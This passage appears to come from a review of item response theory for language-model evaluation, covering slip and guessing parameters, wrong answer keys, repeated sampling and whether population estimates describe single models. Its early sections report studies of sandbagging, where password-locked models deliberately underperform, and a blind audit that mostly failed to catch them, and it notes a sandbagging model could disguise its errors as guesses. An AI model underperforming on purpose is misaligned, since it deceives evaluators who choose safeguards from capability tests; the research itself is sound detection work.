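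Taylor and colleagues later found a much weaker effect when they applied a version of the method to two sandbagging models with 70 billion parameters. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where it performed well. The difference was statistically significant but inconsistent, and accuracy sometimes rose even when the researchers had supplied the password. The team had earlier seen ratios of about 2 in models prompted to underperform. Prompting does not fully explain the higher ratios, because the two password-locked models in the 2024 study had ratios of 3.1 and 5.0. Those models were also smaller, with about 7 billion parameters, and were tested on different tasks.

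### A blind test of sandbagging detection

The noise test came after the main experiment by Taylor and colleagues, a contest between two teams from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, Oak underperformed only on computer-security challenges, and Baobab, Maple and Yew were benign. Some also had odd but harmless habits. A blue team had to find the models that were sandbagging.

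In a practice round with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models, had moderate suspicions about the other, and raised no false alarms. It did worse in the final round, where it spent 160 person-hours on five models without permission to train them. The team correctly flagged Oak but also flagged all three benign models, and it reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was sandbagging. It classified one of the five models correctly, while coin flips would average two and a half.

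The team then had another 80 person-hours in which it could use training. It caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but it also cleared Oak and still suspected Baobab and Yew. It therefore judged two of the five models correctly, catching one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly suspecting two of the three benign ones. The table below gives counts for each method because the researchers consider the sample too small for estimating detection rates.

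| Method | Sandbagging models detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | 0 of 2, with moderate suspicion of Oak | At least 2 of 3 (Baobab and Yew) |
| Varying the prompt | 1 of 2 (Oak) | Some benign models improved more than Cedar |
| Prompting models to incriminate themselves | 0 of 2 | Benign models incriminated themselves about as often |
| Deception probes | 1 of 2 (Cedar) | 2 of 3 (Baobab and Maple) |
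| Training on one example of the same task | 2 of 2 (Oak only after the contest) | At least 1 of 3 (Baobab) |
| Training on other tasks | 1 of 2 (Cedar) | A benign reference model gained 10 points |
| Training models not to refuse requests | 0 of 2 | None |

The deception probes were trained to distinguish a model's activations when it was told to be honest from its activations when it was told to be dishonest. They gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but the team had found nothing suspicious in its transcripts and did not trust the probes enough to act on the scores. This caution was reasonable, since harmless habits also set off the probes in Baobab. Maple's high scores disappeared when the researchers later used a larger, more varied baseline of ordinary conversations. Oak's scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password.

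Training on a single example of the task being tested worked best. It raised Cedar's performance above the level it reached with its password, and the gains across tasks matched how much Cedar had been underperforming. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the security challenges. When the researchers did so after the contest, Oak's success rate rose by about 35 percentage points.

That last figure shows how hard it is to distinguish revealing a skill from teaching one. Oak's password improved its performance on the same challenges by only 13 points. The other 22 points must have come from something else, perhaps learning how to approach the task. An evaluator who attributed the whole gain to sandbagging would have greatly overestimated how much Oak was sandbagging. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions even though it wasn't sandbagging.

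Training on other tasks helped Cedar but not Oak, which fits the earlier finding that examples must come from an area where the model is underperforming. After the contest, the researchers tried noise and two other methods. Probes trained on sandbagging detected Cedar on some tasks but never detected Oak. With sparse autoencoders, the researchers found possible signs of sandbagging in both models, but a feature related to refusing requests was also the most active in the unmodified Llama model. The researchers already knew which models were sandbagging when they ran these later tests, so the results are weaker evidence of what a real audit would find.

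### Elicitation in developers' safety tests

Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so an underestimate can have serious consequences. If training restores the hidden performance, a developer can measure it and choose safeguards without knowing whether the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend training on the task being tested as a short-term precaution, because it restored performance more reliably than any method detected sandbagging. Detection is still useful for finding out whether a model has been acting strategically.

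Greenblatt and colleagues reported in 2024 that major developers planned to include fine-tuning in their evaluations. Anthropic had already tested Claude 3 for dangerous knowledge and hacking ability after training it on examples from an earlier version of Claude. The experiments with Llama 7B suggest that examples from a weaker model may recover only part of a stronger model's ability. Examples written by people would have the same problem if the model's hidden abilities exceeded theirs.

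Fine-tuning may also be impractical for newer kinds of tests. Models that reason at length often develop their own style of reasoning, which training on another model's examples could disrupt. For open-ended work such as scientific research, it may be impossible to write a perfect example. Reinforcement learning avoids that problem if evaluators can judge the results, but it still needs some successful attempts to reward. The audit covered only tasks with clear right answers, and both of its sandbagging models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B.

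### Adding elicitation conditions to item response theory

The usual IRT formulas have no term for the conditions of a test. A statistician can add one:

logit P = a(θ + δ − b)

Here logit P is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, P/(1 − P), and δ (delta) is the effect of a condition, such as a better prompt or a tool. The ability θ, difficulty b and discrimination a mean the same as before. Suppose a = 1 and an item is one unit harder than the model's ability, so b = θ + 1. With δ = 0, the log-odds are −1 and the chance of success is 27%. A condition with δ = 1.2 raises the log-odds to 0.2 and the chance of success to 55%.

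The same condition would raise the chance of success from 95% to 98.5% on an easy item, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on a very hard one. Gains in percentage points therefore depend on item difficulty, while δ measures the effect on a common scale. Only the sum θ + δ affects the predictions, so the statistician has to choose a baseline condition and set its δ to zero.

Estimating δ is simple if a model answers the same items under two conditions and every item has a discrimination of 1. Count the items that change from wrong to right under the new condition, n₊, and those that change from right to wrong, n₋. If the answers are independent given the item and the condition, difficulty cancels out and

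δ ≈ ln(n₊ / n₋)

For example, if 30 of 100 items change from wrong to right and 9 change from right to wrong, δ is about 1.2, with a standard error of 0.38. Taylor and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares these two counts, to confirm that passwords improved their sandbagging models' performance.

Conditions can affect models differently. If a prompt had the same effect δ on every model, it would raise all their scores without changing their estimated order. Sandbagging should appear as an unusually large δ for one model. To recognise it, an evaluator needs to know how much δ varies among benign models. The blue team had only one trusted model for comparison, and the team found that different benign models responded to different prompts.

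A single δ is also suitable only if a condition moves performance in one direction. This may not hold for propensities such as caution, since too little or too much could worsen an answer. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a two-sided version of the logistic curve, in which a model is expected to succeed on an item if the model's propensity falls within a certain interval. A prompt that encouraged caution could help a reckless model and hinder a careful one. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* reports that propensities and capabilities together predicted performance better than capabilities alone.

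The formula answers one of Voudouris and colleagues' objections to IRT, because the evaluator chooses the conditions instead of inferring everything from a fixed table of answers. They note that Fischer's Linear Logistic Test Model, a 1973 extension of IRT, can be applied to items that haven't been tested, because it calculates an item's difficulty from features of the task. An evaluator could combine this model with the formula to estimate the effects of both task features and elicitation conditions. But δ would still not show whether a condition had revealed an ability or taught it, even if δ were very large, as it would be after one example of tic-tac-toe.

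### Choosing which failures to investigate

Elicitation takes a lot of resources, and IRT could help evaluators decide where to use it. Suppose a model's other answers imply a 95% chance of success on each of 40 programming items, but it fails 12 of them. The expected number of failures is two, and if the IRT model is correct and the items are locally independent, the probability of 12 or more is less than one in a million. These failures are more worth investigating than 12 failures on items where the predicted chance of success was 5%.

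The evaluator could begin with quick checks, such as looking for wrong answer keys and running the items again. If the failures persisted, the evaluator could try new prompts and then fine-tune the model on similar items. It makes sense to look for groups of related failures instead of single ones. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* does this when choosing training data: it groups items with similar conditions into "capability slices" and looks for a stable pattern of performance within them.

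This method depends on a good estimate of ability from the model's other answers. It would work better for a model like Oak, which underperformed on one kind of task, than for one like Cedar, whose low scores on many tasks would lower its estimated ability and make its failures seem normal.

Using an IRT model to choose which failures to investigate appears to be untested, and none of the three experiments on hidden abilities did it. Password-locked models would allow a test, because entering the password shows which failed items a model can solve. Researchers could estimate item difficulties from other language models and select the failed items with the highest predicted chance of success. They could then check whether the same amount of elicitation recovers more right answers from those items than from failed items chosen at random.

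## What slip and guessing parameters measure in language models

Slip and guessing parameters seem to offer an easier way than elicitation to separate what a language model can do from what it happened to do on a test. But anything the rest of the statistical model leaves out, such as errors in the answer key, can change the estimated slip and guessing rates. In some cases, the language models' answers can't determine these rates at all.

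### Two explanations for the same answers

Maris and Bechger (2009), in *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model*, prove that if all items have the same discrimination, a response matrix cannot show how much guessing took place. Set every discrimination to 1, and write t = e^θ for ability and β = e^b for difficulty. The three-parameter formula becomes

P = (t + cβ) / (t + β)

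Adding a number k to every t, subtracting k from every β, and replacing each c with (cβ − k)/(β − k) leaves every P unchanged, because the changes cancel in both the numerator and the denominator. The table below shows this with k = 0.5 for two invented items and two invented language models.

| | Original values | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Easier item: difficulty β, guessing c | 2, 0.25 | 1.5, 0 |
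| Harder item: difficulty β, guessing c | 4, 0.25 | 3.5, 0.14 |
| Weaker model: ability t | 1 | 1.5 |
| Stronger model: ability t | 6 | 6.5 |
| Weaker model's chance on each item | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.40 |
| Stronger model's chance on each item | 0.81, 0.70 | 0.81, 0.70 |

In the second column, guessing falls to zero on the easier item and nearly halves on the harder one, but the predicted answers are identical. Collecting more answers to these items would therefore not help distinguish the two columns. Other values of k give the easier item a guessing rate anywhere from 0 to almost 0.5, the weaker model's success rate on that item. The change can also move a model from below an item's difficulty to above it. A third model with t = 1.5 would be below the easier item's difficulty in the first column and above it in the second, with the same 57% chance of success in both. The proof also covers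 slips, because a slip is a guess with right and wrong exchanged.

Maris and Bechger illustrate the consequences with two imaginary psychometricians, George and Frederick, who analyse the same school test. Fewer pupils get very low scores than the Rasch model predicts if abilities follow a bell curve. George keeps the Rasch model and assumes that the weakest pupils never took the test, while Frederick keeps the bell curve and adds guessing to the model. Both models fit the data perfectly, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether pupils guess.

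Either explanation could apply to language models. Many benchmarks are multiple choice, so a model can guess the answer, and researchers often exclude weak models. Liu, Xu and Gu, for example, removed every model with an accuracy below 5%.

Maris and Bechger suggest adding a "don't know" option, which could settle the dispute. If Frederick is right, and pupils know when they don't know, they should either answer correctly or choose the new option. George would find such data hard to explain. The test may be less decisive for a language model, which could repeat a common misconception instead of choosing "don't know".

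Maris and Bechger argue that even if real items never have exactly equal discriminations, nearly equal values still make the best estimates hard to find, and large differences often mean the items don't measure a single ability. Statisticians often avoid the problem by making an assumption. When Land and Bikel first estimated the abilities of their 114 language models, they used one discrimination for each part of a benchmark, so they could not have estimated guessing rates from any one part alone. The guessing rates they fitted later depend on the floor they assumed at this stage.

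### Knowing and guessing in tutoring software

Developers of tutoring software have argued over a similar problem. Bayesian knowledge tracing, a common way to track pupils' progress, uses four numbers for each skill: the chance K that a pupil knows it at the start, the chance T of learning it at each practice attempt, a slip rate s and a guessing rate g. After n attempts, the expected success rate is

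P = (1 − s) − (1 − s − g)(1 − K)(1 − T)ⁿ

*Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* notes that this curve has only three free parameters. K and g appear only in the product (1 − s − g)(1 − K), so a higher guessing rate can make up for less initial knowledge. Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, gave three sets of values, all with T = 0.1 and s = 0.05, that produce almost exactly the same curve.

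| Initial knowledge K | Guessing rate g | First answer right | First two answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

In the first row of the table more than half the pupils know the skill, and in the last almost none do. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) showed in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* that, under mild conditions, only one set of values fits the data, so Beck and Chang were wrong to conclude that the data could not distinguish these cases. Pupils who know a skill tend to get several answers right in a row, while lucky guesses are scattered. Individual sequences therefore contain information that the average curve lacks, as the last column shows.

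Doroudi and Brunskill agree that the best-fitting values can contradict what the parameters are supposed to mean, a problem they call semantic model degeneracy. It can happen when pupils learn in a way that the formula doesn't describe. Beck and Chang's own data include examples. They fitted knowledge tracing twice to records of 360 children reading aloud to a computer, once with prior assumptions about plausible values and once without. The two versions predicted new answers about equally well, with AUCs of 0.620 and 0.614. But under the first, a child needs 15 practice attempts to master the word "twist", and under the second, 22,313. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that a slip or guessing rate is correct.

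Cognitive diagnosis models can produce similar contradictions. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* lists slip and guessing rates for 20 physics items in a US group of students and a non-US group. In the non-US group, item 16 had a slip rate of 0.965 and a guessing rate of 0.112, so students with the required skills succeeded 3.5% of the time and students without them 11.2%. The same reversal occurred on six of the 20 items in that group and two in the US group. Mastery cannot plausibly make students worse at the items, so these rates must have another cause, such as a mistake in the Q-matrix or a failure of the estimation.

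### Slips and guesses that depend on ability

Item 16's slip rate was only 0.139 in the US group. That group had lower slip rates on 16 of the 20 items, so a rate estimated from one group may be a poor estimate for another.

Liao and Bolt (2024), in *Guesses and Slips as Proficiency‐Related Phenomena and Impacts on Parameter Invariance*, compared four-parameter IRT estimates from populations with different average proficiency and found that the more proficient populations tended to have higher guessing rates and lower slip rates. Random events should not depend on ability in this way. In the model they propose, ability affects both guessing and slipping. A test-taker can succeed either by solving an item or by guessing well, but must also avoid slipping.

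Guesses should improve with ability, because someone who can rule out two of four options will guess correctly half the time instead of a quarter. *Modeling person guessing as a random effect* (2026) describes a 2019 formula by Zhu and colleagues in which the success rate of guesses starts at chance and rises with ability for this reason. Slips on long problems should also become rarer as ability rises. On a seven-step problem, raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 99% cuts the failure rate from 52% to 7%, even if the language model knows no new methods.

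Liao and Bolt conclude that their results undermine the usual psychometric models for applications that require item parameters to stay the same across populations. Adaptive testing of language models is one. A slip rate estimated from last year's language models will probably be too high for this year's, so the test will give a new model's failures too little weight.

### Wrong answer keys that look like slips

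Suppose the right answer to a four-option item is C, but the answer key lists B. Weak language models guess and choose B about a quarter of the time. The strongest ones choose C and are almost always marked wrong. The item then has a ceiling near 0 and a slip rate near 1 in the four-parameter formula, only because the answer key is wrong.

Land and Bikel used this effect to search 20,986 items for wrong keys. Most of the items came from benchmarks that ask which of two or more responses to a prompt is better, and the rest were multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. The fitted ceiling alone did not always reveal a wrong key. One wrongly keyed item had a ceiling of 0.73, which would normally suggest that able models slip 27% of the time, but stronger models did worse on it.

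Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, and compared the log-probability of the answers under the two versions. With a ceiling of 0, the curve falls as ability rises. If that version fits better, the answer key may be wrong. Of the 200 items that most favoured the falling curve, 95% had wrong keys, compared with 87% when items were ranked by their ceilings. Counting how often the ten strongest models' answers differed from the key gave 91.5%, so most of the signal comes from these differences.

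In one of these items, about Japanese business etiquette, the supposedly better response says women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Land and Bikel trace other errors to mechanical labelling rules and to older datasets that benchmark developers copied without checking.

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, decided which answer keys were wrong after reading several strong models' judgements, and the 95% figure leaves out items it labelled ambiguous. GPT-5.4 might share the other strong models' mistakes. Removing it from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out an error common to all of them. Land and Bikel also warn that strong models sometimes converge on a tempting wrong option while weak ones answer almost at random. The curve then looks the same as it does for a wrong key, even though the key is correct.

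Wrong answer keys don't explain most items, since the falling curve fitted better for only 874 of the 19,164 analyzed, or about 5%. The share was below 1% for the mathematics questions but 32% for one set of comparisons between chatbot responses, so an average slip rate could mean different things on these two benchmarks. The ceiling was above 0.999 on 12,357 items, almost two thirds, so their fitted slip rates were practically zero. The average slip rate of 0.53 in the MATH study came from a psychometric model without a difficulty parameter. The two studies used different items and formats, but the contrast suggests that many apparent slips disappear once the psychometric model accounts for difficulty.

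Wrong answer keys also produce a kind of "guess", an answer that is marked correct but doesn't show ability. In the response comparisons, Land and Bikel found one reward model, a network trained to score the quality of responses, that agreed with 78% of the keys they had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. This model may have been trained on the same labels, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks.

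### A slip rate for each language model

The usual slip parameter measures how often capable test-takers miss a given item. A developer probably wants to know how often one particular language model fails at things it can do, and the parameter doesn't measure that, even with a perfect answer key.

*Modeling person guessing as a random effect* moves the guessing parameter from items to people. Each person has an ability and a separate tendency to guess, which raises or lowers the floor of every item's response curve. In simulations with 100 to 1,000 test-takers and 6 to 40 items, this version estimated item difficulties and floors more accurately than the ordinary three-parameter model. But the simulated people differed in their tendency to guess, so the ordinary model was wrong for these data. The meaning of the new parameter is also uncertain. On an example item, the floor is 0.34 for a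 person with a low tendency to guess and 0.89 for one with a high tendency, both above the 0.25 expected from random choice among four options.

A statistician could treat slips the same way by giving each language model its own rate, s:

P = c + (1 − s − c)σ(a(θ − b))

Easy items would then provide most of the evidence about slips. Suppose one language model has θ = 2 and no slips, and another has θ = 3 and a slip rate s of 0.05, with a = 1 and c = 0 for both. On an easy item with b = −2, the first succeeds 98% of the time and the second 94%. On a hard item with b = 2, the second does better, succeeding 69% of the time against 50% for the first. The Rasch model cannot reproduce this reversal because it gives the more able language model the better chance on every item. But s would still combine several causes, since a bias towards "yes" or sandbagging on easy questions would also raise it.

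Educational researchers have also estimated the probability that a particular wrong answer was a slip. *Carelessness Detection using Performance Factor Analysis* (2025) describes a method called contextual slip, which looks at a pupil's next two answers on the same skill. If both are right and the pupil probably knew the skill already, the error was more likely to be careless. For example, suppose the slip rate is 0.1, the guessing rate is 0.2 and the pupil has a 50% chance of knowing the skill, with no learning between questions. By Bayes' rule, a wrong answer has a 72% chance of being a slip if the next two answers are right, and a 0.2% chance if both are wrong.

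This method still needs a list of the items that require each skill, and it compares answers to different questions. With a language model, an evaluator can ask the same question again.

### Asking the same question many times

Suppose language model X has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 items correctly, while model Y always answers the same 80 correctly and misses the other 20. After one run through the test, X scores about 80% and Y scores exactly 80%, so the response matrix can't distinguish them. A second run can, because X should correctly answer most of the items it missed the first time, while Y will miss the same 20 again. Over four runs, X should answer about 41 items correctly every time and have mixed results on the other 59, while Y will have no mixed results.

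The same difference determines how much an evaluator gains from repetition. If the items are a random sample from a larger set and the runs are independent, the standard error of the average score satisfies

SE² = (V + W/R) / n

Here n is the number of items, R is the number of runs, V is the variance of the success probability p across items, and W is the average of p(1 − p), the random variation within items. X has V = 0 and W = 0.16, while Y has V = 0.16 and W = 0. After one run of 100 items, both have a standard error of 4 percentage points. After ten runs, X's standard error falls to 1.3 points, but Y's is still 4 because only adding new items can reduce it.

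An evaluator can also use repeated answers to calculate a slip rate for a single language model, without comparing it with others or listing the skills each item requires. The evaluator selects the items the model usually gets right in the first ten runs, then counts how often it misses them in ten more. The rate would be about 0.2 for X and 0 for Y. The two steps need separate runs because a model that guesses will get some items right in most of the first ten runs by luck.

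Real models' answers can vary a great deal between runs. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark of 200 multiple-choice questions for models that use scientific simulation software, reports four runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 under one protocol. The model was always right or always wrong on 41% of the items and changed between right and wrong on 59%. This is the split expected from X, but a mixture of items with different success rates could also produce it. Not all changes between runs are slips, because a model that knows nothing about a four-option item will also get it right on some runs and wrong on others.

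If errors at this rate were random and independent, the score on 200 items would have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points between runs. The observed standard deviation was 4.1 points, but four runs are too few to tell whether errors on different items tend to occur together.

### Repeated answers in latent-trait models

An evaluator can fit an IRT model to repeated answers by replacing each right-or-wrong score with a count, such as 32 right answers out of 40. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) do this with the Rasch model in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*. They ran each of nine language models 40 times on every item in four categories, including following instructions with constraints such as a length limit. They point out that one answer per item isn't enough to separate random variation from misfit, which is a difference between a language model's true chance of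 success on an item and the chance implied by its ability and the item's difficulty.

With 40 answers, the standard error of an observed success rate is at most about 8 percentage points. On the instruction-following items, the observed rates typically differed from the Rasch predictions by 16 to 29 points, depending on the language model. Removing the random variation leaves a difference of roughly 14 to 28 points. The nine language models therefore had consistent strengths and weaknesses on particular items that a single ability doesn't describe. Wang and colleagues had searched for items that each model passed about half the time, so the differences on ordinary items could be smaller.

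Takayama and Shimizu, whose method accepts both counts and answer probabilities, note that asking one language model again reduces noise but does not add another respondent. Estimates of an item's difficulty and discrimination still depend mainly on how many different models answered it. If a model must answer immediately with a letter, the probability it assigns to the correct letter can replace many repeated answers, but it may not match the model's success rate when it reasons first. Takayama and Shimizu also cite a finding that the probabilities reported for GPT-4 Turbo varied between identical queries, even at a setting meant to remove randomness.

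Counting right answers ignores what a model outputs when it is wrong. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, collected 20 answers from each language model on each item and recorded the share of right answers together with their normalized entropy:

e = −Σ p log p / log M

In this formula, p is the share of runs that gave a particular answer, the sum covers all the answers, and M is the number of different answers that any of the models gave to the item. The entropy is 0 if a model always gives the same answer and 1 if it gives all M answers equally often. For example, if M is 4, two models that are each right in 10 of 20 runs can have different entropies. If the first gives the same wrong answer in the other ten runs, its entropy is 0.50. If the second divides its errors 4, 3 and 3 among the three wrong answers, its entropy is 0.89, and its errors look more like guesses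 than the first model's repeated mistake does.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether success rates rise with model strength. They ranked six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, by accuracy on each benchmark. They flagged items on which a stronger model did worse than a weaker one by more than random variation would explain, using a threshold meant to give at most 5% false alarms. They flagged 8% of items on MATH, 32% on MMLU and 56% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

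These reversals are too consistent to be random slips. Wrong answer keys probably cause only a few of the reversals on GPQA, since Land and Bikel's method flagged just 6 of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond. The models may have different strengths, or tend to choose the same wrong options. A weak model that favours one letter would also be reliably right on items where that letter is correct, and could beat a stronger model there.

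### Errors that repeat

Repeated sampling divides a language model's errors into random and consistent ones, but the division depends on how the evaluator selects outputs. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.51 to a wrong option and 0.49 to the right one. Sampling in proportion to these probabilities gives the right answer in about half the runs, while always taking the most probable option gives the wrong answer every time. An evaluator who wants to measure random error therefore has to sample with some randomness and report the setting.

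The consistent part has many possible causes. GPT-4.1's tendency to answer "yes" would make it miss many of the same "no" questions on every run. A language model will also tend to fail repeatedly if it lacks the skill, if the question is badly worded, if the answer key is wrong, or if it works out the right answer and deliberately gives another. All of these can give the same count of 0 out of 40. Entropy can't reliably distinguish these causes, because a strong misconception and a deliberate choice of one wrong option both produce a single repeated answer, and a sandbagging model could also vary its wrong answers to look like a guesser. To separate them, the evaluator has to check the key or rerun the item under changed conditions, for example with the question reworded or a stated penalty for high scores removed.

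## Whether estimates from many models describe any one model

An estimate of one language model's ability depends on the answers of every other language model in the response matrix. Sceptics conclude that latent-trait models describe only how language models differ, not what happens inside any of them. Psychometricians have long argued over the same objection to human tests. Some checks that are impossible with people are easy with language models, but human tests have far more test-takers.

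### Differences between test-takers and causes within them

Suppose an IRT model gives John, an imaginary test-taker, a 70% chance of answering "2 + 2" correctly. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) explains that this could mean two things. John might succeed on 70% of attempts if he could try repeatedly without remembering the question. Or 70% of people with John's ability might always succeed while the other 30% always fail, with no randomness in any one person's answers. Data with only one answer per person can't distinguish between these two interpretations.

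A psychometrician who applies the 70% to John himself has to assume local homogeneity, meaning that the statistical model for the population also holds for each person in it. Ellis and Van den Wollenberg showed in 1993 that this assumption does not follow from the other assumptions of latent-trait models. Nobody can test it on people, because they would have to forget each question before answering it again.

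Language models can answer the same question again from scratch, so Wang and colleagues' experiment with repeated runs in effect tested whether estimates from many models describe any one model. The success rates of individual language models consistently differed from the Rasch predictions, so the population's curve described them poorly on those items. A version with several abilities might do better.

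Borsboom and colleagues also argue that data from many people support only causal claims about differences between people. Such data can support the claim that someone less intelligent than Einstein would have scored lower than he did on an IQ test, but not the claim that Einstein himself would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent. Height is different because we know how to change it within one person. Platform shoes would let Einstein reach a shelf that a taller person can reach. Nobody has shown that intelligence works the same way within people as it does between them.

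Training a language model further is the closest available way to test whether an ability scale estimated from many models also describes changes within one. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, mentions Pythia, a set of language models whose developers saved many copies during training. If the same scale applies within a model as well as between models, a model should master items roughly in order of their estimated difficulty as training proceeds. If the order were very different, the scale would describe only differences between models.

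A good statistical fit does not establish whether estimates from many models describe any one of them. Borsboom and colleagues cite Wood, who showed in 1978 that coin tosses scored as answers fit the Rasch model perfectly. Everyone has an even chance on every item, so the Rasch model gives each person an ability equal to every item's difficulty. They also cite a proof that five continuous traits can produce the same averages, variances and correlations as six distinct types of person. Correlations between scores therefore can't show whether language models differ by degree, as in IRT, or fall into separate classes, as in cognitive diagnosis models. Complete response patterns may contain more information.

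### Realism and prediction

Borsboom and colleagues are nevertheless realists, who hold that a latent trait must exist independently of the test for these statistical methods to make sense. If "ability" were only a summary of the answers to a particular set of items, each set would define a different ability, and the comparisons made in adaptive testing would be meaningless. Standard errors also assume that there is a true value from which an estimate can differ.

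They contrast ability with socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise increases a person's status rather than resulting from it. Latent-trait models assume the reverse order, in which ability causes the answers. This argument shows what psychometricians are committed to when they use these models, but not that language models have such a trait. A sceptic can reply that ability estimates for language models are more like socioeconomic status.

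Weinberger (2015) argued that a trait can't cause differences in scores across a population unless it has an effect within at least one individual. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that a position on a latent scale is like a place in a race. Vincenzo Nibali, who won the 2014 Tour de France, would have finished second if he had ridden more slowly or if someone else had ridden faster. Similarly, a language model's ability falls from 1 to 0 if new entrants raise the group's average by one standard deviation and leave the spread unchanged, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

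Evaluators can prevent this shift by keeping the item parameters fixed, but the ability is then relative to those items. Borsboom himself finds it unsatisfying to interpret ability as purely relative because, for example, that makes little sense of the search for genes for intelligence. Evaluators who want to explain one language model's wrong answers face the same difficulty.

An instrumentalist avoids the dispute by treating ability as a tool for prediction. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this view in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They fitted the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks, partly to look for sandbagging, and scored safe or truthful responses as correct. In one experiment, they estimated the item parameters from three quarters of the language models and predicted the full benchmark scores of the rest. On three benchmarks,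 predictions from about ten adaptively chosen items had 18% to 34% less error than predictions from ten random ones. But with 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. Krumdick and colleagues likewise found IRT most useful for short tests.

Borsboom and colleagues object that instrumentalism can't explain why the predictions work. Instrumentalism also gives no meaning to "slip", because if ability is just a device for prediction, a wrong answer from an able test-taker is just a failed prediction. Accurate predictions are a good reason to use IRT to shorten a benchmark, but they don't justify concluding that a particular language model knew an answer it got wrong.

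### Few models and many close relatives

Even a realist needs accurate estimates. Human tests often have thousands of test-takers. Takayama and Shimizu point out that item parameters are much less precise when estimated from tens or hundreds of language models. Under the Rasch model, each answer provides at most 0.25 units of information about an item's difficulty, so the standard error of a difficulty estimated from N language models is at least 2/√N, even if the models' abilities are known. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) used 24 language models in a two-parameter analysis. For an item with a discrimination of 1, the standard error of the difficulty would be at least 0.41, compared with 0.04 for 2,000 test-takers.

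Discrimination is even harder to estimate. If every language model above a certain ability gets an item right and every one below it gets the item wrong, a steeper curve always fits better, so the best estimate is infinite. Such a perfect split can easily happen by chance when there are few language models. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes an attempt to fit the two-parameter model to 15 language models, far below the 200 test-takers that the paper cites as the usual minimum. A penalty kept the discriminations below 2, but the fit stretched the other parameters instead, with abilities from −15.9 to 11.1 and difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2, and it never converged. The ranking hardly changed, which shows that a plausible ranking can come from meaningless parameters.

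Unstable discriminations matter most when two language models have the same accuracy. As Jo and Wilson note, the models' ability estimates can then differ only because of the discriminations of the items each one missed. If those discriminations are mostly noise, the difference between the estimates is mostly noise too.

Many language models are also close relatives. Of the 192 in the safety study, 36 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Relatives may share training data, and therefore mistakes, but the usual formulas treat them as independent test-takers. Suppose the answers of 36 relatives to an item have a correlation of 0.5 after accounting for ability. Their average is then only as informative as that of

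36 / (1 + 35 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9

independent language models. A leaderboard with thousands of entries may therefore contain much less evidence than its size suggests.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) lists formatting, uneven use of the answer labels and contamination (test questions in the training data) as other shared influences on groups of items. If some language models have seen half the items, their scores on those items will rise together, which violates local independence.

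When a test is revised, comparing language models over time requires some models that were tested on both versions. Costa examined seven systems with results on two versions of METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. If the revision had only shifted the scale, plotting the logarithms of the new results against those of the old would give a slope of 1. The slope was 1.21, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39, so the revision also stretched the scale. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would require about 31 systems with results on both versions.

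### Simulations with known abilities

Researchers don't know the true abilities of real language models, but they can choose them in a simulation. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, then generated artificial response matrices under three common IRT models. Across 18,000 simulation conditions, they compared four estimation tools:

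- marginal maximum likelihood, which finds the best item parameters by averaging over possible abilities
- Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws many sets of plausible parameter values
- variational inference, which replaces that slow sampling with a simpler approximation
- a neural "pseudo-Siamese" estimator of the kind that Zhou and colleagues developed, which estimates abilities and item parameters together.

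Classical methods sometimes became impractical on large benchmarks. Even the methods that could handle the size still gave unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few language models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. Real abilities may well form clusters, such as one of small language models and one of large ones, and it is hard to estimate the difficulty of items that fall between two clusters.

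Some tools also hide the problem by giving only a single value for each parameter. Without a margin of error, an evaluator can't tell a real difference between two language models from noise. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds margins of error to a trained pseudo-Siamese network and checks them against answers not used in the fitting.

Evaluators can also check the response matrix. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) ranks language models by overall success rate and items by how often language models solve them. The Rasch model implies that stronger language models do better on each item and that each language model does better on easier items. The paper measures how often the results violate this order, called the inversion rate, and accepts rates up to 0.3 for both language models and items. After fitting the Rasch model to repeated trials, it checks whether separate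 MCMC runs agree and provide enough independent samples. These checks can detect a failed calculation or a badly fitting scale, but they would not reveal that a fifth of the language models came from one family.

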